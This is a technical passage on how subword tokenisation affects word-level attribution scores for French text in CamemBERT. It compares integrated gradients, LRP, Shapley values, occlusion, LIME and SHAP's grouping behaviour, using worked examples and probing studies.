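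Chefer and colleagues noticed a related problem in film reviews. English BERT splits "joyless" into "joy" and "less", and their maps showed the two pieces supporting opposite verdicts. If the signed scores for the positive class were 0.30 for "joy" and −0.50 for "less", their sum would be −0.20, which correctly counts the word as negative. The variant replaces negative evidence with zero within each layer, so merging the pieces' scores afterwards cannot recover it. If that left 0.30 for "joy" and 0 for "less", the sum, maximum and mean would all wrongly count "joyless" as evidence for a positive review.

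### From 768 numbers to one score

Gradient methods begin by scoring each of the 768 numbers in a piece's vector separately, and an analyst has to combine these values before merging any pieces. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compare two common formulas. If u₁ to u_d are the values for the d numbers in a vector, then:

mean = (u₁ + … + u_d) / d

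L2 norm = √(u₁² + … + u_d²)

Averaging the numbers in a vector ranks pieces in the same order as summing them, because every piece has 768 numbers. Averaging over the pieces in a word can change how words rank, since some words have more pieces than others. The L2 norm can also rank pieces differently from the mean, because squaring removes the signs. For a vector of two numbers, 0.30 and −0.30, the mean is 0 and the L2 norm is about 0.42.

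With the L2 norm, the order of the steps also matters. Suppose each of the four pieces of "infarctus" has a norm of 0.10. Adding the four norms gives 0.40, taking one norm over all the numbers in the word gives √(4 × 0.01), or 0.20, and averaging the four norms gives 0.10. A whole word with a norm of 0.15 would rank below "infarctus" by the first two calculations and above it by the third. Arras and colleagues point out that with the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) or the squared L2 norm, adding the scores of the pieces gives the same result as scoring all the word's numbers together. Both still tend to give higher scores to words with more pieces, because a piece's score is never negative.

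Zaman and Belinkov measured how much the formula matters. They fine-tuned multilingual BERT and XLM-R to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and explained the models' predictions for English sentences and their translations into Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French. They tested faithfulness by checking whether matching words received similar rankings in both languages. For gradient times input, the average correlation was 0.06 when they used the mean and 0.72 when they used the L2 norm. For integrated gradients, it was 0.19 and 0.61. In a separate test on English, gradient times input also agreed better with the words people had marked as important when it used the L2 norm, scoring 0.65 against 0.40 with the mean.

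The size of the gap depends partly on the test. A method that records only how strongly the neurons in one layer respond, whatever the predicted class, reached 0.70 with the L2 norm. Scores can therefore agree closely between translations without containing any information about the decision. When Zaman and Belinkov instead removed the highest-scoring words and measured the fall in the predicted probability, the mean and the L2 norm gave similar results for gradient times input, at 0.29 and 0.31.

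Arras and colleagues tested whether explanations of a verb's singular or plural form pointed to its subject. In the smaller of their two BERT models, one of the two highest-scoring pieces belonged to the subject in 78 per cent of cases with a gradient norm and 29 per cent with gradient times input. In a small Llama 3 model, the figures were 28 per cent with the norm and 37 per cent with gradient times input. A norm may locate important pieces well in a BERT-style model, but it does not show which class they support.

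### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients. The score of input number i is:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

x is the real input, x′ is the reference input, and α runs from 0 to 1 along the straight line from x′ to x. The factor in front of the averaged derivative is the difference between the input number's values in x and x′. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend using all-zero vectors as the reference. A program approximates the integral by adding up derivatives at 20 to 300 points, which they found usually came within 5 per cent. They advise checking that the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), as completeness requires.

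With integrated gradients, summing the scores of a word's pieces is the same as scoring the word as a whole. The formula scores each number in a vector separately. A piece's score is the sum over its 768 numbers, so the summed score of a word in k pieces is the sum over 768 × k numbers. The word can also be scored by treating all its vectors as one long block and measuring how much of the change in output comes from moving that block. At each point on the line, the block's contribution is the sum of its derivatives, each multiplied by the corresponding distance. The block's score equals the sum of the piece scores exactly, because adding before or after the integral makes no difference.

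The result may still depend on the tokeniser. For example, suppose a model's output is the product of two inputs, w for one word and b for another, so that it needs both. Both inputs are 0 in the reference and 1 in the text, and both equal α along the line from the reference to the text. The derivative with respect to w is b, which averages 1/2 as α goes from 0 to 1. The same holds with w and b swapped, so each word gets a score of 1/2.

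Now suppose the tokeniser cuts the first word into two pieces, p and q, and the output is p × q × b. The output is still 0 for the reference and 1 for the text. The derivative with respect to p is q × b, which equals α² and averages 1/3. By symmetry, each of the three inputs gets 1/3, so the two pieces together get 2/3. A word cut into k pieces gets k/(k+1).

Both models give the same outputs for the real text and for the reference, but their outputs differ at points between the two. Halfway, the whole word contributes a factor of 0.5, while its two pieces contribute 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Integrated gradients measures the model along this path, where the split changes the output. Gradient times input uses only the derivatives at the real text and gives each input a score of 1, so splitting the word raises its total score from 1 to 2, though the model's output is still 1.

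Integrated gradients can give a word different scores under different tokenisers and still satisfy implementation invariance, one of the properties that Sundararajan and colleagues require. Under this property, two networks with the same output for every input must receive the same scores. It applies only to networks that take the same inputs, and models with different tokenisers take different inputs.

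The reference input also depends on the tokeniser. It needs four vectors of zeros for "infarctus" if the word is split into four pieces, but only one if the word is kept whole. Since CamemBERT's output can depend on the length of the sequence, splitting the word may change the output for the reference input, F(x′), and therefore the total that integrated gradients divides among the words.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

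Ordinary LRP also aims to preserve a total. In a layer that adds up weighted inputs, the relevance of input i is:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

In this formula, zᵢ is the input, wᵢⱼ is its weight in output j, and zⱼ is the value of that output. Each input receives a share of Rⱼ in proportion to what it contributed to output j. In practice, programs add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. According to Arras and colleagues, the input relevances add up to the class score, ignoring the share that goes to biases, which are constants the network adds to its sums.

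In such a layer, splitting a word does not by itself change the word's total relevance. If a word's two pieces contribute 2 and 1 to an output and another word contributes 1, the pieces receive 0.50 and 0.25 of the relevance. Their sum is 0.75, the same share that a single vector contributing 3 would receive.

Products are harder to handle, and attention consists largely of products. A recent variant, AttnLRP, gives each of two multiplied values half of the relevance. For the product p × q × b, where p and q are the two pieces of a split word, the result depends on the order in which the network multiplies. If it multiplies p by q first, b receives 1/2 and p and q receive 1/4 each, so the word's total is 1/2, the same as if it were not split. If it multiplies q by b first, p receives 1/2 and q and b receive 1/4 each, so the word's total is 3/4.

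Sundararajan and colleagues regard this kind of dependence on internal calculation as a flaw of LRP, because it can give different explanations for two networks with identical outputs. For split words, the dependence could be an advantage, because in this simplified case LRP's word scores would not depend on the split if the network assembled its words before comparing them. Whether that helps with CamemBERT depends on how its layers assemble words.

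### Shapley values

In the notation of Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, lightly simplified, each input is a player, and the Shapley value of player i out of n is:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S runs over every subset of the players other than i, |S| is the number of players in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only those players are present. The factorials weight the terms so that φᵢ is the average change in the output when player i joins, if players join one at a time and every order is equally likely.

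Splitting a word into pieces can raise its score. Suppose the output is 1 if two particular words are both present and 0 otherwise. In any arrival order, only the word that arrives last changes the output. Each word is last in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2. If the first word is now split into two pieces and the output is 1 only when both pieces and the other word are present, there are three players, each of which is last in a third of the orders. Each piece gets 1/3, so the split word's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. With k pieces, the word gets k/(k+1).

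Suppose instead that either word is enough, as when a reviewer calls a film both "magnifique" and "superbe". With whole words, whichever comes first in the order changes the output, so each gets 1/2. If one word is split into two pieces and the model needs both to recognise it, the other word changes the output unless it comes after both pieces, which happens in a third of the orders. The other word therefore gets 2/3, and the split word's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3. With k pieces, the split word's share is 1/(k+1), the probability that the other word comes last.

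Both results assume that the model needs every piece, but sometimes one fragment is enough to identify a word. If the prediction requires both words and any fragment of the split word is enough, the other word changes the prediction whenever at least one of the split word's k fragments arrives before it, which happens with probability k/(k + 1). If either word is enough, the first player to arrive changes the prediction, and that player is a fragment with probability k/(k + 1).

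| What the prediction requires | Word's share if the model needs all k pieces | Word's share if one piece is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Both words | k/(k+1) | 1/(k+1) |
| Either word | 1/(k+1) | k/(k+1) |

The four pieces of "infarctus" can receive a share of either 4/5 or 1/5, compared with 1/2 for an unsplit word. Because a split can raise or lower the share, an analyst cannot correct the bias by multiplying by a constant.

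The choice of v can move a word from one column to the other. To find the output when some pieces are missing, a program can replace them with blanks or average the model's output over plausible texts that contain the remaining pieces. Sarpong and Commey note that these approaches agree only if the features are independent of one another, which the fragments of a word are not. If a fragment occurs in only one word, averaging over plausible texts in effect restores the rest of the word, so the model needs only that fragment to recognise it. If the rest is replaced with blanks, the model may not recognise the word. For a prediction that requires both words, a two-piece word could get 1/3 by one approach and 2/3 by the other. Lundberg and Lee define their SHAP values by the average over plausible texts, but some of their estimation methods assume that the features are independent.

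Shapley values and integrated gradients give the same shares for a product of inputs because both are complete and both give equal scores to inputs that play identical roles and have the same values. If a prediction depends equally on k + 1 such inputs, any method with these properties must give each a share of 1/(k+1), so splitting has the same effect under all of them.

The methods can still disagree in other cases. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, here 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the input with the value 1, because slightly changing the other input never affects the output along the straight line. Shapley values assign half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

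Treating each word as one player removes the effect of the split. All the pieces of a word are then added at the same time, and the share is 1/2 in all four cases, however many pieces there are. This also saves computation, because the phrase "infarctus du myocarde," has nine pieces in CamemBERT and so 2⁹ = 512 subsets, while its three written words have only eight. Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only scores with certain desirable properties, including completeness, but their proof takes the list of players as given. Piece scores and word scores can therefore each be the unique solution to their own game, even though a word's piece scores may not add up to its word score.

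### Occlusion and LIME

Under occlusion, the effect of removing a set of pieces G is:

effect(G) = F(x) − F(x without G)

This subtraction can score each piece separately, or score a whole word at once by putting all its pieces into G. Zaman and Belinkov use the same subtraction in their deletion test, where G contains the highest-scoring words.

Suppose a word has two pieces and the model gives the predicted class a probability of 0.90. Removing either piece lowers the probability to 0.85, and removing both lowers it to 0.40. The pieces' separate effects are 0.05 each and add up to 0.10, but the whole word's effect is 0.50. The sum is 0.40 too low because either piece alone is enough to keep the probability high.

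Adding up the pieces' effects can also overstate the word's effect. If the prediction depends on both pieces being present, removing either one may lower the probability from 0.90 to 0.40, and removing both lowers it no further. Each piece then has an effect of 0.50, and so does the whole word, but the pieces' effects add up to 1.00, which is more than the original probability. The sum is k times the word's effect when all k pieces are necessary, and zero when the pieces can fully replace one another.

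A small Shapley calculation would correct the scores in the first example. With the two pieces as the only players and the rest of the text fixed, removing either piece lowers the probability by 0.05 if it is removed first and by 0.45 if it is removed second. Each piece's score is the average, 0.25, and the two scores add up to the word's effect of 0.50. Removing the whole word gives the same total with one run of the model instead of three.

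Whole-word occlusion may also suit CamemBERT because of how the model was pre-trained. Zaman and Belinkov warn that deleting parts of a text produces inputs unlike the model's training data, so a drop in probability may reflect the strangeness of the input. CamemBERT's pre-training hid whole words, never single fragments of them, so a text with one word blanked out should be closer to its training data than a text with "infarctus" lacking only "arc". This is an inference from the training method, and fine-tuning could weaken it. The analyst must still decide whether to replace a four-piece word with four blanks, which reveal its length, or with one, which shifts the position of everything after it.

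LIME's scores are the coefficients β that minimise:

Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β·zᵢ)² + λ‖β‖²

For each altered text i, yᵢ is the model's output, zᵢ lists which units are present, and πᵢ is a weight that favours texts close to the original. The last term keeps the coefficients β small. Lopardo and colleagues assume that words and tokens coincide, and they leave the interaction between LIME's removal of words and a model's subword pieces to future work.

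For long texts, their formula for LIME's coefficients in the limit of many samples gives each of m units a coefficient of about 6/((m+1)(m+2)) when the output is 1 if all m are present and 0 otherwise. Two whole words therefore get 0.5 each. If one of them is split into two pieces that LIME removes separately, m rises to 3 and each unit gets 0.3. The split word's pieces then add up to 0.6, against 0.3 for the other word, so its share is again 2/3. If LIME removes whole words, m stays at 2 and the split has no such effect.

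### Whether summing solves the problem

In a model that simply adds up the separate evidence from each piece, summing a word's piece scores gives the same total whether or not the tokeniser split the word, provided the pieces together carry the same evidence as the whole. This holds for integrated gradients, Shapley values, LRP and occlusion. When the pieces interact, whether the split still matters after summing depends on the method and on what the analyst expects the sum to mean.

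| Method applied to pieces | Is there a fixed total that summing preserves? | Does the sum equal a direct score for the whole word? |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Yes, exactly |
| LRP | Yes, apart from biases | Depends on the rule for products |
| Shapley values | Yes | Not in general |
| Gradient times input | No | Yes, but only as a local slope |
| Occlusion | No | Not in general |
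| Chefer and colleagues' variant | No | It defines no separate word score |

With integrated gradients, LRP and Shapley values, summing the scores of each word's pieces keeps every part of the prediction in the word scores, whereas averaging them loses some of it. This is a good reason to prefer the sum when applying these methods to CamemBERT. Another reason, for integrated gradients, is that the sum is exactly the score of the word's combined vectors.

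Summing the scores of a word's pieces does not undo the effect of the tokeniser in any of these methods. In the examples, integrated gradients and Shapley values gave the word 2/3 when it was split and 1/2 when it was whole, and each figure was a correct sum. A sum also does not necessarily show how the output would change without the word. The product p × q × b falls from 1 to 0 if the split word is removed, although the word's summed score is 2/3. Measuring the effect of a word's absence requires removing the whole word and running the model again.

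Using words as units from the start removes the need for a rule to merge piece scores, but in French one must still decide what counts as a word. The choice of unit can change a word's score even when the classifier, sentence and attribution method stay the same. Suppose a classifier recognises a complaint in "je n'aime pas" only if "n'", "aime" and "pas" are all present. If the players in a Shapley calculation are written words, "n'aime" and "pas" get 1/2 each. If they are linguistic words, "n'", "aime" and "pas" get 1/3 each, so "n'aime" totals 2/3. If they are tokeniser pieces, "n'aime" totals 3/4, provided the tokeniser separates the apostrophe, as it does in "J'aime", and the classifier needs that piece too.

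## How the model combines the pieces of a word

The pieces of a word rarely play equal roles in a trained model, although the formulas for dividing a prediction among them treat them as equal. One piece may identify the word, another may mark its gender, and a third may add no new information. The network's layers also pass information between the pieces before the classifier receives it. How they do this depends on training, and CamemBERT was first trained to predict hidden words.

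### Whole-word masking

In pre-training, Martin and colleagues masked all the pieces of a written word together. When the program selected "l'école", it normally masked the article, the apostrophe and the noun, and the model predicted each of them from the rest of the sentence. It could not use "l'" to narrow down the noun, or the noun to work out that the article was elided.

Some pieces of a selected word may have stayed visible, because the program left 10 per cent of the selected pieces unchanged. Martin and colleagues do not specify whether it made that choice once per word or once per piece. If it chose separately for each piece, at least one of the four pieces of "infarctus" would have stayed in place about a third of the times the word was selected (1 − 0.9⁴).

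The small gain in XNLI accuracy from whole-word masking almost disappeared when Martin and colleagues trained on CCNet, another collection of web pages. On the test set, the model trained with whole-word masking scored 81.9 per cent, compared with 81.8 for one trained by masking individual pieces. The effect on name recognition was also tiny and changed direction between the two collections. Martin and colleagues pre-trained each model only once, so differences this small could be due to chance. They did not compare explanations, and it is unknown whether whole-word masking spreads explanation scores more evenly over the pieces of a word.

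There is some reason to expect an effect, because a model trained to predict single pieces learns to guess a fragment from its neighbours. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, show the result in English BERT, which splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir". The usual way to estimate a sentence's probability under BERT is to hide one piece at a time and add up the log probabilities it gives the hidden pieces. But "so" is easy to guess when "uven" and "ir" are visible, so a rare word can look far more probable than it should. Kauf and Ivanova corrected this by also hiding the later pieces of the same word. On BLiMP, a large test of grammatical knowledge, the correction raised the score of RoBERTa, the model whose design CamemBERT follows, from 85.4 to 86.7.

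These results show that a model that reads in both directions can often recover a missing fragment from the rest of the word. This supports the idea that masking only "tu" in "infarctus" would change a prediction very little. However, the English models were trained on exactly this task, while CamemBERT had little or no such training, so a missing fragment might affect its predictions more. Guessing a fragment is also a different task from classifying a text without it.

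### Where an encoder stores a word's grammar and meaning

The most relevant evidence for French comes from *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (Ács, Kádár and Kornai, 2021), which tested two multilingual encoders, Google's multilingual BERT (mBERT) and XLM-R, in nine languages including French. It used probing, which keeps the model fixed and trains a small classifier to predict a property of a word, such as its gender, from the model's vectors. If the classifier succeeds, the vectors contain that information. For words split into several pieces, the study compared nine ways of turning the pieces' vectors into a single input for the classifier, including using the first piece's vector, the last piece's, or the mean.

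The table gives their French results for the sixth of the models' 12 layers. Each cell lists the scores for the first piece, the last piece and the mean.

| Property | mBERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|
| Gender of nouns | 88.3 / 96.7 / 96.0 | 93.3 / 93.5 / 95.2 |
| Gender of adjectives | 87.7 / 93.2 / 92.3 | 83.2 / 92.0 / 88.7 |
| Form of verbs | 95.5 / 100.0 / 99.5 | 93.5 / 99.3 / 99.3 |
| Part of speech | 97.4 / 97.4 / 97.6 | 97.5 / 97.6 / 97.7 |
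| Names | 93.8 / 93.2 / 94.1 | 90.1 / 89.5 / 90.5 |

For gender and verb form, the last piece usually does much better than the first, probably because French marks both mainly at the ends of words. The exception is noun gender in XLM-R, where the gap of 0.2 points is too small to matter in a test of 200 sentences. For names, the first piece does slightly better than the last. When Ács and colleagues let a small network learn how much weight to give each piece in the grammatical tests, it gave the last piece the most weight for more than 80 per cent of words across the languages. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) compared only the first and last pieces in the same two encoders and found the last piece better for 98 per cent of its tasks.

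The gap between the first and last pieces of a word shrinks in the higher layers, probably because the pieces exchange information at each layer, so the first piece's representation gradually includes more information from the ending.

Neither study tested CamemBERT. XLM-R is the more similar model, since it also combines the RoBERTa design with SentencePiece, but its vocabulary is nearly eight times as large. Ács and colleagues also split each sentence into linguistic words before running the tokeniser. "École" therefore received the marker for a preceding space even after "l'", which would not happen in ordinary text. Their French results therefore provide little evidence about how an encoder handles elision.

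Meaning seems to be less concentrated at the end of a word than grammar is. In *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*, Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024) compared the similarity of vectors for pairs of English words with a similarity measure based on WordNet, a database that organises words by meaning. BERT splits one of their words, "tomfoolery", into "tom", "fo", "ole" and "ry". Averaging the vectors of a word's pieces usually gave the best match with WordNet. Split words often had poorer vectors than whole words, but had better ones among nouns with several meanings. Two split words also tended to have more similar vectors than two whole words, so the vectors may partly reflect the splitting.

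To tag words, Martin and colleagues fine-tuned CamemBERT with an added layer that reads only the final vector of each word's first piece. They also tried leaving CamemBERT unchanged and passing the average of each word's piece vectors to another program. The two approaches scored 89.1 and 89.6 in name recognition, and were similarly close in grammatical tagging. The first tagger apparently lost little accuracy by reading only first pieces. This suggests that fine-tuning can bring the necessary information to whichever piece the classifier reads. A text classifier reads the marker at the start of the text, so there is no built-in reason for the first or last piece of a word to matter most.

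### Word assembly in decoders

Most recent work on how models combine the pieces of a word, which researchers call detokenisation, concerns decoders. In these models, the kind behind chatbots, each piece can draw only on itself and the pieces to its left. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) describes the hypothesis that early layers combine the pieces of words and phrases into coherent units.

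In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether the decoder Llama 2 distinguishes 10,000 English words from nonsense made by shuffling their pieces. A simple classifier told the two apart with up to 89 per cent accuracy from the last piece's vector, but only 61 per cent from the second-to-last piece's, so the model seems to recognise a word only once it has reached the end. They then inserted the last piece's vector into a prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the right word in 64 per cent of cases. For 22.6 per cent of the words, no layer's vector worked.

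In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) forced Llama 2 to read common words in two pieces, such as "po" and "or" for "poor", and "err" and "or" for "error". The model rebuilt "poor" well and "error" badly. They then copied the attention output at the last piece from the successful run into the failed one to see whether the model would now build "poor". Across 6,409 such pairs, copying this output in the second layer closed 53 per cent of the gap between the runs. Copying the output of the feed-forward step, which processes each position separately, had a similar effect when the pairs shared their first piece rather than their last. Attention therefore carries a signal from the earlier piece to the last one, and the feed-forward step combines the two.

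Where a word is cut affects whether the model can combine its pieces. Llama 2 continued the text after "ad" and "vanced" much as it did after the whole word "advanced", but after "advance" and "d" it continued with "raft" or "iet", as if the "d" had started "draft" or "diet". The second cut worked less well even though it is closer to the grammar of the word, which fits Labrak and colleagues' finding that splitting French medical terms at morphemes did not reliably help.

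Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all 12 decoders they tested. The decoders that learn a separate vector for each position in the text, as CamemBERT does, needed 5 to 10 layers to assemble a word split into two pieces. Those that use rotary encoding, which represents relative positions, needed 1 to 5. These layer counts can't be applied directly to CamemBERT, which has only 12 layers, while the decoders with learned positions have 24 to 48. The experiment covered only words that the tokeniser normally keeps whole, because it needed the whole word for comparison, so it excluded words like "infarctus", which CamemBERT has never received in one piece.

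A more basic reason for caution is that CamemBERT, unlike a decoder, reads in both directions. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) suggests that decoders may collect information at the last piece because each piece can draw only on the pieces before it. For example, a decoder cannot connect "Space" with Seattle's tower until it reaches "Needle". In CamemBERT, the "inf" of "infarctus" can draw on "arc", "tu" and "s" from the first layer, so the information could gather at any of the four pieces or remain spread among them.

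Studies of other encoders show that information can move in both directions. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) found that, of BERT's 144 attention heads, four give more than half their attention on average to the previous piece and five to the next. The neighbouring piece often belongs to another word, so these heads are not necessarily combining the pieces of a word. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) reports a head that does combine them, but in a translation model. *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken* (2019) reports that part of each piece's original vector bypasses the attention step in every layer, so each position in a translation encoder keeps much of the information about its own piece. An encoder may therefore represent the whole word at several positions without making their vectors identical.

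### Attention to punctuation and separators

Attention can also concentrate on pieces that carry little information about the text. BERT places a marker called a separator at the end of each text segment, and *What Does BERT Look At?* found that a substantial share of attention goes to it. Each head's attention weights have a fixed total, so they must go somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant to that head. The paper proposes that the separator receives this unneeded attention, since changing how much it receives has little effect on BERT's output.

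Punctuation may have a similar role. According to the survey *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), BERT's heads attend heavily to the marker at the start of the text in the early layers, to the separator in the middle layers, and to full stops and commas in the final layers. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) found that in the last layer of fine-tuned classifiers, the start marker attended most to the separator for most tasks, but to punctuation for three. One of these was RTE, which, like XNLI, tests whether one sentence follows from another.

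The pattern depends on the input. *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (2022) found very little attention to either marker when the input was program code. A large weight can also exaggerate a piece's influence, because a head multiplies each weight by a vector, and a short vector contributes little even with a large weight. The *Primer* reports that the special markers look less important once the analysis includes the vectors' lengths.

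CamemBERT's apostrophe could attract attention in the same way, though no published study seems to have tested this. It might do so because it is very frequent, like the comma and the full stop, and because it adds little information after an elided "l" or "j", where the missing space already shows that the letter is joined to the next word. However, the apostrophe also stands between two parts of a written word, so CamemBERT may use it to connect them, in which case a high score would reflect that use.

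For word-level explanations, a high-scoring apostrophe would be a bigger problem than a high-scoring full stop. An analyst can easily omit a separate full stop from the display, but the apostrophe's score normally becomes part of the score for "l'école" or "j'aime". A word would then seem more important after an elision, as in "l'école", than after a space, as in "une école".

The hypothesis would be fairly easy to test. An analyst could collect the attention scores of apostrophes and their neighbours in a set of classified French texts, then mask only the apostrophes and measure how much each prediction changes. If an apostrophe had a high score but masking it changed almost nothing, that would suggest it only absorbs spare attention. If the prediction did change, the analyst would have to check whether the cause was the missing apostrophe or the odd input created by masking. Repeating the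 test with integrated gradients or LRP would show whether the problem is limited to attention scores.

### What a high score on one fragment means

The meaning of a high score depends on whether the method scores a piece of the input or a position inside the network. Integrated gradients, applied to the input vectors, estimates how much the piece itself contributed, so a high score for "ment" in "anticonstitutionnellement" means the adverb ending may have affected the prediction. Attention weights from an upper layer describe a position, and by that layer the vector at "ment" may contain information from the whole word, so a high score could reflect the stem, the ending or both. Chefer and colleagues' variant traces scores back towards the input, but it follows only the attention weights, not the feed-forward steps that help assemble words in decoders.

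The layers process "arc" in "infarctus" together with its neighbours, and its vector may come to represent a heart attack. A high score on "arc" therefore does not show that the classifier treated the text as being about bows. Because the pieces can substitute for one another, the score also does not show that "arc" was necessary for the prediction, and a low score on "inf" does not prove that the model did not use it.

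Masking "arc" alone, and then all of "infarctus", would help to separate these cases. If only the second mask changes the prediction, the evidence supports a claim about the word but not about the fragment. If masking "arc" alone has a large effect, the fragment matters in that text, though the classifier may be using it only to recognise "infarctus". To test whether "arc" has an effect of its own, the analyst would have to put it in a different word and see whether the prediction moves in the same direction.

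## How explanation software rebuilds French words

To mask the whole word "infarctus", a program must identify its four pieces. Analysts usually leave this to an explanation library, and libraries differ in how they do it. Some score every piece separately, while others divide the text into words first. There seems to be no published output from these libraries for a French sentence with an elision, so the results for "J'aime le camembert !" have to be inferred from papers, documentation and code.

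### Word indices in Hugging Face tokenisers

Hugging Face's "fast" tokenisers can return a word index for each piece. Pieces with the same index belong to the same word, and the markers at the ends of the text have no index. The indices come from an initial split that the tokeniser makes before it looks up any pieces. English BERT splits at spaces and punctuation marks, so "don't" has three indices, for "don", the apostrophe and "t".

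Hugging Face's documentation lists CamemBERT's tokeniser among the fast ones. It has no rule for apostrophes and marks only spaces, so it probably splits text at spaces first. In that case, ▁J, the apostrophe and "aime" all have index 0, "le" has 1, the three pieces of "camembert" have 2 and the exclamation mark has 3. A program that merges pieces by index would then give "J'aime" one score, and the reader could not tell whether it came from the pronoun or the verb. This is an inference from the tokeniser's design, but anyone with CamemBERT installed can check it by printing the sentence's indices.

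An analyst who wants separate scores might split the text first and give the tokeniser a list: "J'", "aime", "le", "camembert", "!". The indices then follow the list. However, the tokeniser adds a space before each item, so the model receives "▁aime" instead of "aime". This happened when Ács and colleagues prepared their French sentences this way. The scores would then be for a slightly different input than the classifier normally reads.

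Character positions avoid this problem. A fast tokeniser can report where each piece begins and ends in the original text. In the example, "J" is character 1, the apostrophe is character 2 and "aime" covers characters 3 to 6. If a separate French tokeniser places the word "J'" at characters 1 and 2, a program can assign the first two pieces to that word and keep "aime" separate. The program should ignore spaces when it compares positions, because a piece such as ▁le may or may not include the space before it.

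### Interpreto

Interpreto, a Python library for explaining Hugging Face models, scores words by default because, according to *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), subword pieces and special markers can be hard to interpret. Users can choose to score pieces or sentences instead. The library offers ten attribution methods: four alter the input (LIME, occlusion, Sobol and a form of SHAP) and six use gradients.

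When words are the units, methods that alter the input can hide all the pieces of a word at once, so they need no merging rule. Gradient methods such as integrated gradients first produce numbers for each piece, which the program must then combine. Two analysts who both accept the default setting could therefore be using different kinds of score, one computed for the whole word and the other merged from its pieces.

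The library probably takes its word boundaries from the model's tokeniser. In a figure by Poché and colleagues that applies occlusion to the decoder Qwen3, the library appears to keep "interpretability" whole but split "open-source" into "open" and "-source". Qwen3's tokeniser first splits "open-source" in the same place. For CamemBERT, the same method would keep "J'aime", "l'école" and "donne-t-il" whole, so the "word level" setting would treat each written word as one unit.

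### How SHAP groups pieces

The SHAP library, which implements Lundberg and Lee's method, scores the pieces from whatever tokeniser it is given. According to its documentation, the text display shows each token's importance over the corresponding part of the text. With CamemBERT's own tokeniser, "J'aime" therefore gets three scores, and so does "camembert". SHAP's *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, a tutorial on English film reviews, nevertheless describes the output as word-level importance. Common English words are mostly single pieces, so readers of the tutorial may never notice the difference.

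SHAP's text explainer saves time by arranging the pieces in a tree. Neighbouring pieces form small groups, small groups form larger ones, and the whole text is at the top. Suppose a group has two halves, L and R. If f(L) is the model's output when L is visible and R is hidden, the scores of the halves are:

score(L) = ½ [f(L) − f(neither)] + ½ [f(both) − f(R)]

score(R) = ½ [f(R) − f(neither)] + ½ [f(both) − f(L)]

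The two scores add up to f(both) − f(neither), the effect of the whole group. The program then splits L in half, once with R hidden and once with R visible, and keeps splitting down to single pieces. The results are Owen values, a version of Shapley values for players who belong to fixed groups. According to SHAP's documentation, correlated features together get the credit they would have had if treated as a group.

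This property is useful for word-level explanations. If all the pieces of "camembert" form one group in the tree, their scores add up to the score the word would have received as a single unit in the same tree. The sum can no longer be interpreted this way if the tree first joins some of those pieces to another word.

*shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记*, a programmer's notes in Chinese on versions 0.39 and 0.40 of the shap library, traces the code through the English example "What a great movie! if you have no taste." A function called merge_score rates each pair of neighbouring groups, and the program repeatedly joins the highest-rated pair. The first pairs it joined were "what a", "great movie", "if you" and "have no".

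The ratings may favour English BERT. The merge_score function may give priority to pieces that begin with two hash signs, which mark the continuation of a word in WordPiece, and to English endings such as "'t" and "'s". The Chinese notes give the function's name but not its rules, so this is unconfirmed, and an analyst would need to check merge_score in the installed version. If so, neither rule would help much with CamemBERT, because its pieces don't use hash signs to mark a continuation, and the apostrophe in a French elision comes before words such as "aime" or "école", not English endings. The program also decodes the pieces before grouping them, which normally removes ▁, the only sign of where a written word begins.

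Without a rule about words, the tree depends on where the pairing starts. If the program paired the pieces of the French sentence from the left, as it did with the English one, the first groups would be "J'", "aime le" and "camember". The remaining "t" would probably join "camember" next, so "camembert" would be a group by luck, but "aime" would join the article "le" before it joined its subject. If the pairing started one piece later, the groups would be "'aime", "le ca" and "membert", and the pieces of "camembert" would come together only as part of "le camembert".

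These groups can appear directly in the scores because the program limits how many times it evaluates the model. In the versions that the Chinese notes describe, it stops dividing groups after about 248 evaluations by default, then shares the score of each unfinished group equally among its pieces. Even the short English example reached this limit. "Great" and "movie" each scored 3.89, and all six pieces from "if" to the final full stop scored −0.17. The program had stopped before separating "great" from "movie", so their equal scores do not mean that the two words were equally positive.

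Sharing a group's score equally among its pieces favours split words when an analyst sums the pieces. Suppose the group "le camembert" has a score of 0.80 when the software reaches its limit on model evaluations, set by `max_evals`. Each of the four pieces gets 0.20, so "camembert", which has three, totals 0.60 and "le" gets 0.20. If the tokeniser had kept both words whole, each would have received 0.40. Taking the mean gives both words 0.20, which removes the split word's advantage but still does not show which word influenced the model. A run of identical scores is therefore a reason to raise `max_evals` and repeat the calculation.

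ferret, a library that brings several explanation methods together, runs SHAP through the same kind of text masker and tree. Its SHAP scores for French text are likely to depend on the grouping in the same way.

### Splitting the text before scoring

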